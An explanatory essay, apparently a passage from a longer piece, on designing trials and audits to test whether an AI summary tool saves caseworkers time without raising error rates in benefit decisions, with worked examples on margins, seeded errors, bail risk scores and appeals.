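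The two points are the trial's non-inferiority margin, like the 20% in MASAI, the breast screening trial. A trial with a wider margin needs far fewer participants.

| Margin | Claims in each group | Extra wrong decisions a year, if errors rise by the full margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,100 | 400 |
| 2 points | 3,500 | 800 |
| 3 points | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 560 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 140 | 4,000 |

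A tool that improves accuracy can pass with fewer claims. If it cuts the error rate from 10% to 9%, about 1,500 claims in each group are enough to rule out a rise of two percentage points. Counting each type of error separately requires more claims. If half of the errors are wrong refusals, ruling out a rise of one percentage point in those takes about 7,500 claims in each group.

The agency decides 7,000 claims in about nine weeks, so the two-point trial needn't take long. But auditing those claims at an hour each takes 7,000 hours, as much time as the tool would save in four months.

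### Who should set the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which audits AI decision models, counts a method that saves resources as more efficient only if its results are also non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. It defines that margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, but notes that its own margin of two points is the smallest its comparisons could show. That may be acceptable for comparing software, but an agency that reasoned this way could run a small, cheap trial and then choose a margin wide enough to suit the trial.

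Copying a margin from medicine wouldn't help either. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, with a margin of eight points, and an HIV trial with a margin of 12 points. With an eight-point margin, the benefits agency would need only about 220 claims in each group, but the tool could pass while raising the error rate from 10% to nearly 18%.

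Setting the margin puts a value on a wrong decision. If the tool saves 32 minutes per claim and adds two errors per hundred, it breaks even when an error is as bad as losing about 27 hours of work. With five extra errors per hundred, the figure is under 11 hours. The officials who answer for the decisions should set the margin, not the company selling the tool or a team that has promised savings. They should hear from claimants' representatives first and publish the margin before the trial starts. They should also set separate margins for wrong refusals and wrong awards, because wrong refusals harm claimants and wrong awards cost taxpayers money.

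### Testing people when the AI is wrong

If most summaries are accurate, even a large trial includes few bad ones, so the agency can learn more about how caseworkers respond to them by planting errors. It might change a date or delete a symptom in 100 summaries and count how often caseworkers notice, which would measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If 10% of the tool's summaries contain an error, caseworkers would have to handle about 1,000 ordinary claims to see 100 flawed summaries. The agency should run this test on closed claims, or stop the decisions before they reach anyone.

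Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures he had copied from another company's accounts, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. He also cites research showing that people often miss rare items in visual searches, so a test full of errors may make caseworkers look more vigilant than they normally are. A catch rate also doesn't show how many mistakes caseworkers would have made without the tool.

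*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) instead used real mistakes, made by an AI agent that predicts whether intensive care patients will die. The study selected 72 cases, and the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of them (46%, compared with 26% among all its patients). In 20 of those 33 cases, at least two of three clinicians were wrong too. Clinicians rated the agent's predictions as at least defensible in 84% of their reviews. Asking experts whether advice seems reasonable is therefore a poor way to find out how often it is right.

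After a test like this, evaluators have to reweight the results to match the normal proportions of good and bad summaries. Suppose caseworkers decide 95% of claims correctly with a good summary and 50% with a bad one. They would get 74% right if 46% of the summaries were bad, but 83% if 26% were.

Joint Activity Testing covers the range from good to bad AI output. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patient cases. They rated how worried they were about each patient, from 1 to 10, either without AI or with an AI prediction, AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or both. The researchers then looked separately at cases where the AI did well, moderately and badly. They explain the method in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance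 in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On this measure, 100% worse means that participants no longer told the two apart, and anything beyond that means they worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

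An average could hide this. If a hospital's AI were at its best for nine patients in ten and at its most misleading for the tenth, nurses would do roughly 43% better on average. But the study had only ten cases, so it is much better evidence of how people respond to misleading predictions than of how often they will encounter them.

AI Frontiers acknowledges that this kind of testing takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. It would still cost the benefits agency much less than the full audit. If each of its 50 caseworkers decided 12 closed claims, using a mix of good, mediocre and poor summaries, the test would take about 1,000 hours.

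### Person alone, AI alone and both

The agency could also have an AI model decide the same claims on its own, as a test. This takes almost no extra staff time, because the auditors have already worked out the right answers. If the AI alone were more accurate than caseworkers with summaries, the caseworkers would be missing or overruling good information. The agency might then change what the tool shows them. This result would not necessarily justify removing the caseworkers, since someone still has to answer for the decision.

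*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) recommends comparing the assisted person with whichever alternative performs better. In the clinical studies it uses, the AI alone clearly beat clinicians who had its help. It also proposes a method for spending a limited budget on the comparisons that matter most. In a simulation with a fifth of the full budget, the method's typical error was a third smaller than a standard method's, but still about as large as the gain the researchers were trying to measure. A better design therefore can't fully replace a larger sample.

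### When only some decisions reveal the outcome

Auditors can check a decision on a benefit claim by deciding it again from the file, but they can't check a prediction about someone's behaviour this way. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A court can therefore count mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare decisions despite this problem. They ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history, and it is used to recommend either release without a deposit or cash bail. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the assessment.

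Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 550 | 565 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail, would not have committed a crime | Unknown | 15 fewer |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | Unknown | 5 fewer |

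Per thousand cases, the judge with the score releases 15 more people who stay out of trouble. Both groups had the same number of such people, so 15 fewer of them must have received cash bail. The judge also releases five more people who go on to commit a crime. That makes ten fewer mistakes in total, although we don't know how many people in either group were mistakenly given cash bail.

This works only if the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it. Seeing the score in one case also must not change how the judge decides the next case.

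In the real trial, the score made no statistically significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but they analysed interim data and present the results as an illustration. If about a quarter of the people released were rearrested, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of seven points either way, before adjusting for defendants' characteristics. Ruling out a two-point rise in mistakes would take about 24,000 cases in each group. That is far more than the benefits agency would need, because the researchers have to infer half of the mistakes.

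The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well that would have worked. They still found that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge did better overall if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive.

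The lack of a clear benefit fits other research on criminal courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Agreement and trust

Some evaluators measure how often people follow the AI's advice or how much they trust it, but the risk-score trial shows why these measures can mislead. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge's decisions agreed with the score's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see them and 76% when the judge could. The judge relied on the score a little, but there is no clear sign that the decisions got better or worse.

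An agreement score is also a poor measure of the doctors Sivaraman and colleagues describe, who respond to doubtful advice by ordering another test. The nurses in the Joint Activity Testing study didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, so a trust score couldn't have been a good guide to the predictions' accuracy.

### During and after the rollout

If the agency plans to introduce the tool gradually, it can randomize the order in which offices get it. With eight offices, two might start each month, and the agency would compare offices that have the tool with those still waiting. The hospitals that tested stroke alerts did something similar. A staged rollout lasts longer than a short trial, so it can show whether caseworkers check less as they get used to the tool. But eight offices are too few to measure a small change in errors, and the agency has to separate the tool's effect from anything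 else that changes over those months.

The Evaluation Task Force suggests that when everyone already has access to a tool, evaluators can randomly choose who receives encouragement or training to use it. This can work for measuring time saved but rarely for measuring errors. Suppose reminders raise the share of claims for which caseworkers use the tool from 50% to 70%. Only a fifth of the tool's effect then appears as a difference between the groups, so the agency needs 25 times as many claims. It would need about 950 claims in each group to detect the time saving, but 88,000 in each to test the two-point margin on errors, which is more than four years of claims across both groups.

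A better option is to keep processing a small random share of claims without AI after the launch. At 5%, the agency would have 2,000 unaided claims a year. If it audited these and 2,000 AI-assisted claims, after a year it could rule out a rise in the error rate of about 2.7 percentage points. Without the unaided group, the agency couldn't tell whether a change in the error rate came from the tool or from a change in the claims.

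Appeals are an easier source of evidence, though they are slow and mostly reveal wrong rejections. They are also easy to misread, as an invented example in the Evaluation Task Force's guidance shows. Officers assess 20,000 grant applications with an AI fraud detector and 20,000 without. They reject 10% with AI and 5% without, and the same share of rejections is overturned on appeal in both groups. The guidance concludes that using AI did not lead to more legitimate applications being rejected. But officers rejected twice as many applications with AI, so the same share means that twice as many rejections were overturned.

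Comparing successful appeals per hundred rejections is a mistake. Officers with AI rejected 2,000 applications and officers without it rejected 1,000, so if applicants overturned 10% of rejections in each group, they won 200 appeals in the AI group and 100 in the other. The agency should compare successful appeals per hundred applications. The guidance does recommend checking decisions directly if wrong rejections are a serious concern.

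### Checklists and official guidance

The Evaluation Task Force's general advice covers much of what a good trial needs. It advises departments to consider random assignment first, record how people worked before the AI was introduced, and check whether the tool affects some groups differently. For a document-summary tool, it suggests that an independent expert score the finished briefings without knowing which involved AI, and that evaluators check whether any invented facts ended up in the briefings.

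But its invented example for that tool repeats the Home Office's mistake. Civil servants take 3 hours 15 minutes per briefing with AI and 4 hours 55 minutes without, and score 80% for quality with AI and 81% without. The guidance concludes that saving time did not reduce quality. It reports that the time difference was statistically significant despite the small sample, but it gives no margin of error for the quality scores and no limit on how much worse they could have been with AI.

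Other public bodies rely on this guidance. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* refers police forces to it and calls a randomised trial the most robust method. HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, the government's evaluation handbook, includes the guidance as a supplement.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* summarises medicine's reporting standards for AI studies. DECIDE-AI, for early studies, emphasises safety problems and how people use the system. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials, emphasise which version researchers tested, how people interacted with it, and whether the patients differ from those in the data used to develop the AI. These standards make a trial easier to judge, but a trial that follows them may still be too small to measure errors. The review also warns that a tool that reduces opioid prescribing may look safe when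 it is denying patients treatment they need. An evaluator who counted only harmful prescriptions would miss that harm.

Lijo's checklist is the only one of these written specifically for claims of time saved. Evaluators should

- say which average they use, and which tasks and workers it covers
- time the work in both groups instead of asking people how much time they saved
- audit finished work blind in both groups, and give a margin of error for the difference
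- report the break-even error cost if one way of working is faster and the other more accurate
- record checking time and repairs where the software allows it
- report the price of running the AI separately
- allow for the fact that each worker handles many tasks
- define any subgroups before seeing the data
- back up any claim that the work needs no review with enough clean audits
- publish the analysis plan in advance and state how large an effect the study could detect.

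Ignoring the item about workers and tasks makes results look more certain than they are. In Lijo's simulation of a study with 16 workers, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time when he treated every task as independent.

Choosing subgroups after seeing the results can be even more misleading. Suppose an AI gets every type of task right 80% of the time. An evaluator tries each type ten times and labels it reliable if the AI succeeds at least nine times. By chance alone, 38% of the types will earn the label, and the AI's measured success rate on them will be 93%. An agency that dropped its checks on those types would later find that the true rate was still 80%. The evaluator can avoid this error by using half of the results to choose the types and the other half to measure success.

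Lijo writes that nothing on his checklist is expensive. That may be true for a brief full of figures, which software can check, but the blind audit of benefit decisions takes 7,000 hours. For judgment tasks, evaluators should also separate wrongful refusals from wrongful grants and set a non-inferiority margin, neither of which is on the checklist.

### When the tool changes every month

By the time the agency has finished its trial and audit, the company may have replaced the model. The Evaluation Task Force recognises this problem and recommends rapid, repeated evaluations, though it notes that some randomised trials take only a few months. Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book* (2026) reports that the Treasury's revised handbook has a new annex on "test and learn", an approach in which departments adapt a project repeatedly before assessing its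 full impact.

If a new version of the tool makes the old error rate unreliable, it makes the old time saving unreliable too. An agency can't reasonably use last year's 32% time saving in its business case while arguing that the tool changes too quickly to audit. It can ask the company to keep one version unchanged for the nine-week trial.

To test later versions, the agency could keep a few hundred closed claims for which experts have listed the facts every summary must include. Running a new version on these claims would quickly show whether it leaves out more of these facts than the old one. This wouldn't show how caseworkers respond, and they may check a better tool less carefully. The agency would therefore need to repeat the 1,000-hour test with caseworkers after major changes, and keep auditing the claims it decides with and without AI.

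The audit of current claims would measure the average effect of several versions of the service. This is still useful because the agency is deciding whether to use a service that keeps changing, and its claimants experience that average effect. But the average could hide one bad version, so the agency also needs the test on closed claims.

None of this gives a small agency enough cases. An agency that decides 300 claims a year would need more than 20 years to collect 7,000. It could run a joint trial with other agencies that do similar work. Otherwise, it could use the tool but still have caseworkers read every file in full, and count only the time they save under that rule.
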